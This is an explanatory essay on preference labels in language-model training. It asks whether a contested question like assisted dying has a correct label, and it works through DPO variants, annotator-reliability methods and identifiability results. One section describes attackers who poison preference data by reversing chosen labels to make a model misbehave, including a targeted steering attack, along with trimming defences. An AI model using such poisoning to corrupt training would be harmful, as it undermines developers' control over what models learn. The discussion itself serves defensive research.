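# Is there a true preference label for contested value questions?

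## What is a preference label, and what would make one correct?

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to predict how passages in a huge body of text continue. They then train it further to act as an assistant, partly using human judgments. In a task called a comparison, a person called an annotator reads a prompt with two candidate answers and says which is better. The recorded verdict is a preference label.

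Annotators misread, misclick and get tired, so some labels are wrong, and researchers have designed training methods meant to work despite them. But calling a label wrong requires some idea of what the right one would have been, and where people's values differ, it is not obvious that there is a right one.

Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers to the prompt "Should assisted dying be legal?" Both answers describe existing laws accurately, read clearly, and mention the other side. Answer A emphasizes autonomy and argues that a dying adult of sound mind should be able to decide how to die. Answer B emphasizes protecting the vulnerable and argues that once the law permits assisted dying, old, ill or disabled people may feel pressure to ask for it. If 70 annotators choose A, it is unclear what it would mean to say that the other 30 were wrong.

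### How developers collect comparisons

Developers ask for comparisons because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, according to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The book also describes the collection of this data as one of the most opaque parts of the field. One of the fuller public accounts, now several years old, is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, wrote instructions for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors tried to infer what the user who wrote each prompt wanted. They ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which saves effort because ranking four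 answers yields six comparisons and ranking nine yields 36. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In the assisted-dying example, two annotators picked at random would agree only about 58% of the time.

A preference label depends on the scale annotators use and how much of their rating is kept. Lambert recounts that Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so every annotator had to favor one answer. Other developers use a five-point scale that allows ties. Most then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. Without a tie option, an annotator who thought the two assisted-dying answers equally good is recorded the same way as one who strongly preferred the winner. The winning answer may also be bad, since annotators compare it only with the other answer shown.

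Ordinary users also provide comparisons when a chatbot shows them two replies and they choose the one they like. A small contract for professional labels may cost about $500,000 for six weeks of deliveries, and buyers expect to throw out much of the early batches for poor quality. A buyer who does so already has some standard for what a good label is.

### From labels to a trained model

The usual next step is to fit a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a numerical score. Annotators never supply scores, so developers have to infer them from the labels, and for this they mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between two hidden scores. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the scores,

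P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores 0.85 more than B, the formula gives A a 70% chance of winning, whether the scores are 0.85 and 0 or 10.85 and 10. Comparisons can therefore reveal the differences between scores but not their absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

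Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Each label incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability that the formula assigned to the verdict the annotator actually gave. For 70 labels in favour of A and 30 in favour of B, the average penalty is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.61 if A leads by 0.85, and 0.73 if A leads by 2. The fitted gap thus settles at about 0.85. (Developers rarely put one pair to a hundred people. They collect a few verdicts on each of many pairs, and the reward model generalises from similar cases.)

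With a gap of 0.85, we should expect 30 dissenting verdicts in a hundred whether the dissenters slipped or hold other values, so the calculation gives no reason to call those 30 labels mistakes. In its standard form, the formula does assume that one set of scores governs everyone's choices. Liu and colleagues call this an assumption of homogeneous feedback and note that real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. The idea of a correct label comes in with methods that repair bad data. For instance, *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) treats the recorded labels as "true preferences flipped" with some small probability.

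Once developers have a reward model, they use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty, weighted by a number β, keeps the language model from changing too much from what it was before this training.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known mathematical result: for any given scores, one can write down the language model that strikes the best balance between high scores and the penalty. They then turned the equation round, so that the score of an answer y appears in terms of the language model itself:

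r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + c.

Here π(y) is the probability that the model under training produces the answer, π₀(y) is the probability that the original model produces it, and c is the same for every answer to the same prompt. Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, c cancels. Developers can then substitute the expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on the labels. Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one.

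Suppose we apply this algebra to assisted dying, with β at 0.1 and an original model that is equally likely to answer A or B. To match a 70% preference for A, the trained model must become about 4,800 times as likely to produce A as B. It would give the two answers in the proportion 70 to 30 only if β were 1. A moderate majority among annotators can therefore make the model's answers nearly uniform, so it matters a good deal what that majority represents. Rafailov and colleagues call the hidden score the "ground-truth reward", which is natural mathematical shorthand but does not specify what kind of truth it is.

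### Preference labels in 2026

Developers now use other sources of reward alongside human comparisons. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses two alternatives. In mathematics and coding, software can often check whether an answer is right, and developers reward the model for passing the check. For more open-ended tasks, they may write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have another model judge each criterion. Developers can also use written principles. In Constitutional AI, a model ranks answers by applying principles that people have chosen. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) refers to the model's "Constitution", whose rules include hard constraints.

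Developers still use preference labels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training. Developers have not made public how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from other AI systems. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert says developers use preferences "when there is no right answer", such as when judging which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Although that description, taken literally, rules out a correct label, the phrase "correct label" could sensibly mean at least four things.

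### Four meanings of "the correct label"

The correct label could be the one the annotator would give without a slip, the answer a named group prefers, the answer people would prefer under idealised conditions, or the answer that is in fact better. Suppose Ruth, one of the 70 who chose A, thought B was the better answer because she holds that the law should above all protect people who might feel pressed to die. She clicked on A because she confused left with right. On the first reading, her correct label is B. Each annotator then has their own correct label, and everyone who recorded the answer they meant to choose was right to do so.

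Some choices are harder to classify as slips than a misclick. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, mentions annotators who favour an answer because its length makes it look helpful, or who reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If someone pointed this out, some of them would disown the choice and others would defend it. Whether Ruth's click was a slip also depends on which question she thought she was answering. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes preferring something as a good example of its kind from preferring it all things considered. Ruth could oppose assisted dying and still think A was the better explanation, in which case her click on A would not have been a slip.

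A developer may care less about Ruth than about some group, and then the correct label is whatever that group prefers. Even with Ruth's vote corrected, the hundred annotators favour A by 69 to 31, so the group's label is A although Ruth's own is B. But the developer has to specify the group. It could be the hundred annotators, the adults of one country, people with a terminal illness or the company's staff, and there is no reason to expect them all to prefer the same answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT followed the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves. They also tested how well reward models predicted the labels of contractors they had not been trained on. The models predicted 69.6% of those labels, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they had been trained on. The drop is small, but the contractors left out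 belonged to the same hired team, so the result is weak evidence about anyone else.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that a group of annotators can have. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers may overrule them at will. They may provide evidence, either about some independent fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority as a representative sample of the public, whose vote settles the matter much as a legislature's does, without any claim to have found the correct answer. Even once the group is chosen, someone has to decide whether the label should be the majority's choice (A) or the split (69 to 31). Coyne favours the split when the aim is to report community standards, because the spread of opinion is then what the label should estimate.

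People also choose in ignorance, so the correct label could be what they would prefer if they knew more and reasoned better. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes an AI system that does what a person would want if "rational and informed". Suppose that 30 of A's supporters assume legal safeguards work as written, and would switch to B after a week with the evidence. The idealised majority would then favour B by 61 to 39, although the actual majority favours A. The evidence could just as easily move people the other way. Idealised preferences might not settle on a single label, either. The same paper cites David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any ends, so the hundred might learn everything relevant and stay divided. Nobody can observe these idealised preferences, so any method that aims at them needs a theory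 of which influences to remove.

Finally, one answer might be better regardless of what anyone thinks or would think. The two answers are equally accurate and clear, so the difference would have to be moral. If a dying person's say over their own death really does outweigh the risk to others, A is the better answer, even though Ruth meant B and a better-informed majority would have chosen B. People have long disputed whether moral questions have true answers of this kind. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that some labelling tasks have no ground truth, because reasonable people who fully understand the task can still disagree.

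Even if there is a moral truth here, the 70 votes may not be evidence of it. Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne invokes for factual matters, explains when a majority is a good guide. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. The vote is therefore evidence for A only if we already have grounds to think that annotators judge such matters better than chance. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) make a related point about labelled data in general in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, where they argue that annotators can agree with one another because they share the same flawed assumption.

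These distinctions rarely matter for ordinary facts. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone asks who the president of South Africa is, and the annotator prefers the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to the one naming Jacob Zuma. An attentive annotator, an informed public and the facts will nearly always support the same label there. A developer can therefore call that label correct without specifying which sense is meant, but has to specify it when the question is about assisted dying.

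Someone who believes there are no moral truths can still call a label correct in most of these senses. What Ruth meant to click is a fact about Ruth, and what a group prefers is a fact about its members. What they would prefer with more information is also a fact about them, though it is harder to establish. Only the claim that A is actually the better answer requires a moral fact. Choosing whose preferences to count is still a value judgment. The idealised conditions also have to be described without moral terms, because if "reasoning better" means "giving autonomy its proper weight", then what people would prefer under those conditions depends on a moral fact.

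Developers could at least tell annotators which sense they mean. Coyne shows how much the wording matters. "Which best fits company policy?" asks for the designers' view, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks for a report on the community. Contractors working on InstructGPT had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator comparing the two assisted-dying answers could read this instruction as a question about OpenAI's policy, public opinion or their own conscience. A dataset built on it may well contain all three kinds of verdict, with nothing to show which is which.

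## How do noise-robust training methods rely on a correct label?

A developer with such a dataset can train on the labels as they are or try to correct for the bad ones. Correcting for them requires a noise model, a mathematical description of how correct labels become incorrect. In the simplest noise model, every comparison has a correct label, and a fixed fraction of those labels are flipped at random.

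### Robust DPO and conservative DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues built a method called robust DPO on this noise model. In their set-up a label comes about in two steps. Hidden scores first produce a correct label through the Bradley–Terry model, so the answer with the higher score usually wins but sometimes loses. Then, with probability ε, something reverses that label before it reaches the dataset. The flip rate ε is the same for every comparison. It has to be below one half, since at one half the recorded labels would be coin tosses. If a share q of the correct labels favours A, the recorded share p will be

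p = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q).

The first part is the labels for A that were not flipped, and the second is the labels for B that were flipped to A. Ruth's misclick is such a flip. A sincere vote for B is not, and the set-up allows for it because q can be less than 1. But how much of the recorded dissent counts as sincere depends on the value of ε.

Ordinary DPO imposes a penalty L(A) = −log P(A preferred) for every recorded label in favour of A, and a matching penalty L(B) for every label in favour of B. When a label is a flip, this is the wrong penalty. Robust DPO replaces the penalty for a recorded A with

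[(1 − ε) · L(A) − ε · L(B)] / (1 − 2ε),

and does the same with A and B exchanged for a recorded B. If ε is 0.2, a recorded A costs 1.33 L(A) − 0.33 L(B).

Suppose the correct label is A. Four times in five the dataset shows A, and the loss is 1.33 L(A) − 0.33 L(B). One time in five it shows B, and the loss is 1.33 L(B) − 0.33 L(A). On average, the coefficient of L(A) is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and the coefficient of L(B) is 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. The average loss is therefore L(A), the same as ordinary DPO's loss on the correct label, and statisticians call a loss with this property unbiased. This holds at any flip rate ε below one half, because (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε.

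The correction has a price in data. For a simplified class of language models, Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the error in the trained model's parameters is at most of the order of

1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. To keep the error as low as it would be with clean labels, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many of them. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

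The proof also assumes that the developer knows ε. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues recommend trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where nobody knows the true rate, they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best results with 0.1. But the held-out labels are also recorded labels, so they contain the same mixture of slips and sincere dissent as the training labels.

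Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed conservative DPO in 2023. Its loss has a plus sign where robust DPO has a minus, and the loss for a recorded A is (1 − ε) · L(A) + ε · L(B). This is a form of label smoothing. With ε at 0.2, training treats each label for A as 80% a label for A and 20% a label for B. Once the model gives A more than an 80% chance of winning, a further label for A pushes that figure back down. In robust DPO, every recorded A pushes the model further toward A, however lopsided its scores already are, and only opposing labels on the same or similar comparisons hold it back. Chowdhury and colleagues object that the conservative loss is biased, because its average differs from the loss on correct labels.

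### A sincere split of 70 to 30

Suppose all hundred annotators of the assisted-dying comparison meant what they recorded, so the true flip rate is zero. The table below shows what a developer gets by assuming some other rate. Robust DPO solves the earlier equation for q, which gives q = (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε). The last column again uses β = 0.1 and an original model equally likely to give either answer.

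| Method | Assumed flip rate | Share for A that training aims at | Gap between scores | How many times likelier A becomes than B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | none | 0.70 | 0.85 | 4,800 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 130 |
| Robust DPO | 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 59,000 |
| Robust DPO | 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.61 | 9.8 million |
| Robust DPO | 0.3 | 1.00 | no limit | no limit |

With ε at 0.2, robust DPO in effect supposes that 20 of the hundred annotators recorded the reverse of what they meant. About 17 of the 30 votes for B become votes for A gone wrong, and about 3 of the 70 votes for A become votes for B gone wrong. At 0.3, all 30 dissenters count as supporters of A who slipped. Above 0.3 the formula calls for more than 100% support for A, and the loss has no finite minimum, so training can keep lowering it by widening the gap between the scores. (Developers stop after a set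 number of steps, so in practice the model would end up extreme rather than infinitely so.)

Conservative DPO moves the other way, toward an even split. This gives the minority more weight whether they hold different values or have made a factual error. If 95 out of 100 annotators preferred the answer with the right date, conservative DPO at the same setting would aim for a 77% preference for that answer.

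If 20 annotators had misclicked, the right figure would be 0.83, not 0.70. So the result depends on whether the developer counts dissent as error when choosing ε. Existing estimates do not always separate dissent from error. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of preference pairs in modern datasets may be "corrupted or inconsistent". A developer who set ε to 30%, the middle of that range, would reduce a sincere minority of 30% to zero.

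### Lopsided flips and flips that depend on the answers

A single flip rate for all comparisons is unrealistic even for ordinary mistakes. An annotator might favour answers from GPT-4 over answers from the older GPT-3 regardless of quality, so most flips would go in one direction. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that this asymmetry makes no difference to a method that scores the gap between two answers. The order in which a dataset lists the answers is arbitrary, and swapping them reverses the label, so shuffling the order evens out the two flip rates without changing the loss. In their example, the first answer is truly better in 80% of pairs, and flips affect only the remaining pairs, half of which are mislabelled. After shuffling, the data behave as if every label had a 10% chance of being flipped.

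Nishimori and colleagues also removed the need to know the flip rate. They chose losses for which the penalties of the two verdicts always add up to the same constant, K. If A is correct, the average penalty with flips is then

(1 − ε) · L(A) + ε · (K − L(A)) = (1 − 2ε) · L(A) + εK.

With this kind of loss, label flips shrink the loss and add a constant to it, so the model with the lowest loss on correct labels also has the lowest loss on flipped ones. However, such a loss recovers only which answer ranks higher, not by how much. One such loss penalizes a verdict by 1 minus the probability the model gives it. In the assisted-dying comparison, where 70% of verdicts favor A, the average loss is 0.7 − 0.4 × P(A preferred), which is lowest when the model gives A a 100% chance. The same prediction would minimize the loss if the split were 51 to 49 in favor of A.

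The guarantee depends on the explicit assumption that an answer has the higher true reward exactly when annotators choose it more than half the time. This is hard to dispute when the only noise is accidental mislabeling, because if annotators all agree and mislabel less than half the time, the majority label in a large sample will still match their shared view. On a contested value question, the assumption amounts to saying that the majority is right.

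Other researchers let the flip rate vary between comparisons. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe annotation as labelling "according to true human intention", followed by contamination that flips some labels. A small classifier estimates each comparison's flip probability from the length of the two answers, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and how far apart the model currently scores them. A comparison with an estimate of exactly 0.5 has no influence on training. Above 0.5, training favours the answer the annotator rejected.

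Xu and colleagues attribute most noise to outside factors such as distraction or tampering. Annotators may well make more mistakes when they compare long answers of similar quality, but they may also sincerely disagree more often. A classifier trained on labels alone could learn to expect flipped labels wherever annotators often disagree, whatever the reason.

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) distinguish mislabelled data, where chance reverses a label, from uncertain data, where annotators find the answers hard to separate. They represent uncertainty by dividing the gap between the true scores by a number ω before applying the Bradley–Terry formula, so a larger ω moves the choice probabilities closer to 50%. If ω were 1.9, an underlying preference of 83% for A would appear as 70%, the same as with a flip rate of 0.2. But they define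 mislabelling relative to a noise-free dataset and uncertainty relative to a true reward model, and neither definition deals separately with annotators who weigh autonomy and protection differently.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Some annotators are more careful than others, and a developer who knows who recorded each label can take this into account. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the correct answers and the annotators' error rates together. The method starts with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority label for each item. It then measures how often each annotator agrees with the guess, gives more weight to those who agree more often, and uses the weighted votes to improve the guess. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

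Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time chooses one answer, and two annotators who are each right 60% of the time choose the other. Assume the three judge independently and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The odds are 9 to 1 for the first answer based on the first annotator alone, and 2.25 to 1 for the second answer based on the other two. Together, these give odds of 4 to 1 for the first answer, so the first annotator has an 80% chance of being right.

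Cao and colleagues adapted this idea to language models in a method they call RE-PO. Their first assumption has the heading "A Latent noise-free preference". It holds that behind every recorded label lies another, "the label we would obtain in the absence of annotation errors". Where Dawid and Skene needed several people to judge the same item, RE-PO can use the language model in training as a second opinion. Let P be the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded verdict, and η the annotator's estimated reliability, meaning the share of their labels that are correct. The probability that this particular label is correct is then

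w = Pη / (Pη + (1 − P)(1 − η)).

Training counts each label as w of a vote for the recorded answer and 1 − w of a vote for the other. After training, the method updates each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels.

Random clicks from spammers don't change the model. Someone who clicks at random has a reliability of 0.5, so the formula gives w = P, and the training target is the probability the model already assigns.

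Suppose Daniel, one of the 30 who chose B, did so after careful thought. The model gives his verdict a probability of 0.2, and his estimated reliability is 0.7. The weight of his label is then 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or 0.37. If all of Daniel's labels get this weight, his reliability also falls to 0.37, and in the next round the weight of each label is 0.13. Training now counts his vote for B as 13% of a vote for B and 87% of a vote for A. His label moved the model slightly toward B in the first round, from 0.2 toward 0.37, but in the second round it moves the model toward A. A supporter of A with the same initial reliability, whose verdict the model gives a probability of 0.8, goes from 0.7 to 0.90 and then to 0.97.

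These figures come from applying the full update each time. In the version Cao and colleagues ran, reliability starts at 0.9 and changes in small steps. Daniel would also lose much less influence if he dissented only occasionally. If he had earned a reliability of 0.9 on comparisons about dates and arithmetic, his vote on assisted dying would keep a weight of 0.69. Annotators lose the most influence when they are in the minority on a large share of the questions they judge.

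Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on each annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true distribution of preferences. They acknowledge that this assumption is idealised and that a badly misaligned starting model could lead to high confidence in incorrect labels. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators who often disagreed, most of the estimates ended up near 1, with a persistent tail well below. The paper describes the low scorers as noisy annotators whose labels were "systematically inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences". That description fits both careless annotators and careful ones with unusual values, and the reliability scores do not distinguish between them.

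### Labels that an attacker has altered

Random labeling errors partly cancel out, but deliberate ones don't, because someone who wants a model to behave badly can choose which labels to reverse. In the contamination model, an attacker inspects the whole dataset and changes up to a fraction ε of it in any way. The developer has no flip probability to correct for, so they look for a result that can't be far wrong whatever the attacker did.

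In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) limit the effect of corrupted labels by trimming the data. They fit a reward model, set aside the fraction ε of comparisons to which it assigns the lowest probability, refit it to the rest, and repeat until the fit stops improving. They then train the system cautiously against the range of reward models that remain plausible. If the data cover the possible behaviours well, the trained system falls short of the best one by an amount roughly proportional to ε. Under weaker conditions, the shortfall grows with the square root of ε or faster.

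If a developer trimmed only the assisted-dying votes, they would remove votes for B first because those are less probable. Removing 20 of the hundred votes would leave 70 for A and 10 for B, or 88% for A, and removing 30 would leave only votes for A. Mandal and colleagues would regard this effect as partly intended, since their introduction lists "inherent human subjectivity" alongside malicious tampering as a source of less accurate reward estimates.

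Trimming can also be neutral between the two sides. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, start from the fact that, in a simplified kind of model, reversing the label on a given pair of answers always shifts training by the same amount, which depends on how different the answers are and not on which one won. A developer who fears up to K reversed labels can therefore remove the K comparisons where a reversal would do the most damage, or reduce their weight, without guessing which labels the attacker reversed. Votes for A and votes for B on the same pair of answers are then treated the same way.

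Yang and colleagues treat the dataset as it existed before the attack as correct, including the labels from every sincere dissenter. This is the least controversial notion of a correct label in this literature, because it doesn't require judging whether the annotators were right. The defence can still discard honest labels, and it discards more of them than necessary if the developer sets K too high. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer applies.

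### What the methods do well

Robust methods succeed most clearly when researchers add the label errors themselves. Chowdhury and colleagues had a small language model complete film reviews, and a sentiment classifier provided the true score for how positive each review was. They then flipped 40% of the preference labels. Robust DPO still averaged 0.99 out of 1, the same as ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. With the flipped labels, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and conservative DPO averaged 0.83.

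Robust DPO does less well in later comparisons. Nishimori and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and set robust DPO's flip rate to the true value. An AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers 55.2% of the time for robust DPO, 55.5% for ordinary DPO, and 60.7% for the best loss that Nishimori and colleagues proposed. An unbiased loss is right on average over all the possible sets of flipped labels, but a developer trains on only one set.

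Xu and colleagues also reversed 40% of labels in a test. A small model trained with their method agreed with 71% of clean held-out labels, compared with 52% for ordinary DPO and 48% for robust DPO. The flips depended on features of the answers, a pattern that their classifier is designed to detect and that a single flip rate can't represent.

Some labeling errors need no special treatment. Im and Li proved, for a simplified model of training, that ordinary methods stay accurate until the rate of flipped labels approaches one half, if the comparisons are clear-cut and there are enough of them.

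Noise-robust training can greatly reduce the damage from sabotaged labels. Yang and colleagues reversed 48,000 of 160,000 labels in a dataset of Reddit posts, choosing those with the greatest effect. They then measured how far the resulting model's choices diverged from those of a model trained on clean labels. Trimming cut this divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. It helped much less against a subtler attack that steered the model toward a chosen target. The best defence against that attack combined trimming with a penalty on large changes, and the divergence was still 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

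Robust methods can also find labeling mistakes that nobody introduced on purpose. In one comparison that Cao and colleagues examined, the prompt asked for the topic of a text as a single number. Both answers gave the right number, but the one marked as better then added a series of invented exercises, several of them wrong. RE-PO estimated a 0.037 probability that this label was correct. Few people would defend the label, and a method that catches such cases without human review is useful.

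The same paper reports gains on data with no artificial flips. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against reference answers, adding RE-PO to DPO raised Mistral 7B's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5%. On MultiPref, where the disagreement is real, the rate for a Llama model rose from 36.7% to 41.1%. These gains are good reasons to use the method for a general assistant, but they are weak evidence about contested value questions because one automated judge determines the score. A model that no longer reflected the views of people like Daniel could still score well.

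## Can comparison data distinguish mistakes from real disagreement?

A robust method requires an estimate of how much of the dissent in a dataset is error. Developers have to choose this flip rate themselves because they can't estimate it from the labels in the usual kind of dataset. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that when anonymous annotators see a comparison once and have to pick a side, the labels can be used to infer which way people lean on average but not why they differ. Collecting more labels this way doesn't help, but asking annotators in a different way does.

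### Three populations with the same labels

Suppose a very large number of people compare the two assisted-dying answers, and 70% of the labels favour A. At least three kinds of population could produce this result.

In a wavering population, each person has a 70% chance of choosing A every time they are asked. This would happen if everybody preferred A but chose B by mistake 30% of the time. In a divided population, 70% of people always choose A and 30% always choose B. In a largely indifferent population, 40% always choose A, and the other 60% have no preference and choose A or B with equal probability because the form requires an answer.

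| Population | Labels for A | Two annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, gives different answers | Choices with a "no preference" option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 70% | 42% | 42% | 70% A, 30% B |
| Divided | 70% | 42% | 0% | 70% A, 30% B |
| Largely indifferent | 70% | 42% | 30% | 40% A, 60% no preference |

Two annotators picked at random disagree when one chooses A and the other B, which happens 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time in all three populations. Researchers can tell the populations apart only by asking the same person again. A waverer's two answers also differ 42% of the time. In the divided population nobody changes their answer, and in the largely indifferent one only the coin-tossers do, half the time.

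A developer would want to treat these populations differently. If slips explain all the wavering, robust DPO with a flip rate of 0.3 would suit the wavering population, but it would be wrong for the divided one. In the largely indifferent population, nobody prefers B, but most people wouldn't mind getting it. Saravanan and colleagues showed that any test that uses anonymous forced choices to distinguish two such populations has at least a 50% chance of error for one of them, however many labels it uses.

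### The theorem and its proof

Let a person's lean on a comparison be the probability that they favour A minus the probability that they favour B. Someone who always chooses A has a lean of 1, a coin-tosser has a lean of 0, and a member of the wavering population has a lean of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Saravanan and colleagues describe a population with three numbers:

- μ is the average lean.
- τ is persistent disagreement, which they define as the variance of the leans. It is zero if everyone leans the same way to the same degree, however erratic their answers are.
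- α is the probability that a randomly chosen person has no preference when asked.

All three populations have a μ of 0.4. Persistent disagreement is 0 in the wavering population, 0.84 in the divided one and 0.24 in the largely indifferent one, where α is also 0.6.

The share of forced choices that favour A is (1 + μ)/2, so a 70% share fixes μ at 0.4. The theorem is that these labels are compatible with every combination of α and τ that satisfies

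α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²,

and with no others. For a 70/30 split, α can be anything from 0 to 0.6, and τ can be anything from 0 to 0.84 − α. The range narrows as the vote becomes more lopsided. At 95 to 5, α is at most 0.1 and τ at most 0.19. The labels are therefore least informative about the sources of disagreement when the vote is close, as it often is on contested value questions.

The proof first derives the limits. A person who has no preference 60% of the time can't have a lean larger than 0.4 in either direction, because they favour each option at most 40% of the time. Across everyone, the average size of the lean is therefore at most 1 − α. Leans lie between −1 and 1, so squaring them can't increase their size, and the average squared lean is also at most 1 − α. Subtracting μ² from the average squared lean gives the variance, and hence the limit on τ.

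Every combination within the limits can occur. For any permitted μ and α, the population could consist of identical people, which makes τ zero. It could also consist of people who always prefer A, people who always prefer B, and a share α who never have a preference, which puts τ at its upper limit. Mixing these two populations in different proportions gives every value of τ in between without changing the share of labels for A. This argument does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model, so a more flexible reward model would not solve the problem.

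The theorem also assumes that people without a preference choose each answer equally often, so it may overstate how informative forced choices are. Suppose 10% of people prefer A, 30% prefer B, and the other 60% have no preference but all choose A because it is longer. A gets 70% of the labels, although most people with a view prefer B. A developer who doesn't know how undecided people choose may not even be able to tell which answer people prefer on average.

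### Asking twice and offering "no preference"

Repeated questions recover persistent disagreement through a simple formula:

τ = 2 × (disagreement between two annotators − disagreement of one annotator with themselves).

For the largely indifferent population, this gives 2 × (0.42 − 0.30) = 0.24. Random variation affects both kinds of disagreement, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the part due to stable differences between people.

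If Ruth and Daniel were asked again, Ruth would probably click on B, as she meant to the first time, and Daniel would choose B again. Repeating comparisons can therefore separate careless annotators from steady dissenters, which RE-PO's reliability scores can't do.

A developer can calculate the flip rate from self-disagreement if everyone has a settled verdict and each label has an independent chance ε of being reversed. A person asked twice then gives different answers with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so self-disagreement of 32% would imply a flip rate of 0.2. But the calculation fails for the largely indifferent population. Self-disagreement there is 30%, which would imply a flip rate of about 0.18 and an underlying split of 82 to 18, although nobody in that population prefers B. Collecting more pairs of forced choices would not expose the error, because a population with that flip rate and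 split would give the same pairs of answers in the same proportions.

A "no preference" option would expose it, since 60% of people would take it. By itself, however, this option doesn't distinguish the wavering population from the divided one. Saravanan and colleagues proved that the two additions together determine μ, τ and α. A single "no preference" button still lumps together people who find the answers equally good, people who can't compare them and people who decline to judge, so a developer who cares about the difference needs separate buttons. (Whether one of these responses could be the right one is a further question.)

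How many answers are needed depends on how fine a distinction the developer wants to draw. Saravanan and colleagues consider a rule under which the developer collects more information when α is above some threshold, personalises the model when α is low and τ is high, and treats the disagreement as noise when both are low. If the true values are at least 0.1 away from the thresholds, their bounds guarantee the right decision on one comparison with 95% probability from about 61,000 single forced choices, 15,000 repeated pairs and 1,000 answers with a "no preference" option. Halving the distance to the thresholds quadruples these numbers.

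These are worst-case guarantees, and smaller samples can be useful. Asking ten people twice would usually be enough to tell the wavering population from the divided one, since the chance that all ten waverers give the same answer twice is 0.58¹⁰, or 0.4%. Finer estimates need more answers. With 512 forced choices and 64 repeated pairs, the estimate of τ for the largely indifferent population would have a standard error of about 0.12, half the size of τ. Collecting this many answers would be practical only for a small sample of comparisons.

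Saravanan and colleagues tested their rule with 512 forced choices per comparison, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with the extra option. The rule reliably chose the right action only when it had both kinds of additional data. All the annotators were simulated to match the theorem's assumptions, so the tests confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about how people would respond.

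### Strength of preference

Anonymous comparisons also conceal how strongly people prefer one answer over another. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) considers several types of user, each with its own hidden scores for the answers, and a developer who wants the answer with the highest average score. The paper proves that no method can reliably learn even the ranking of answers by average score from anonymous comparisons.

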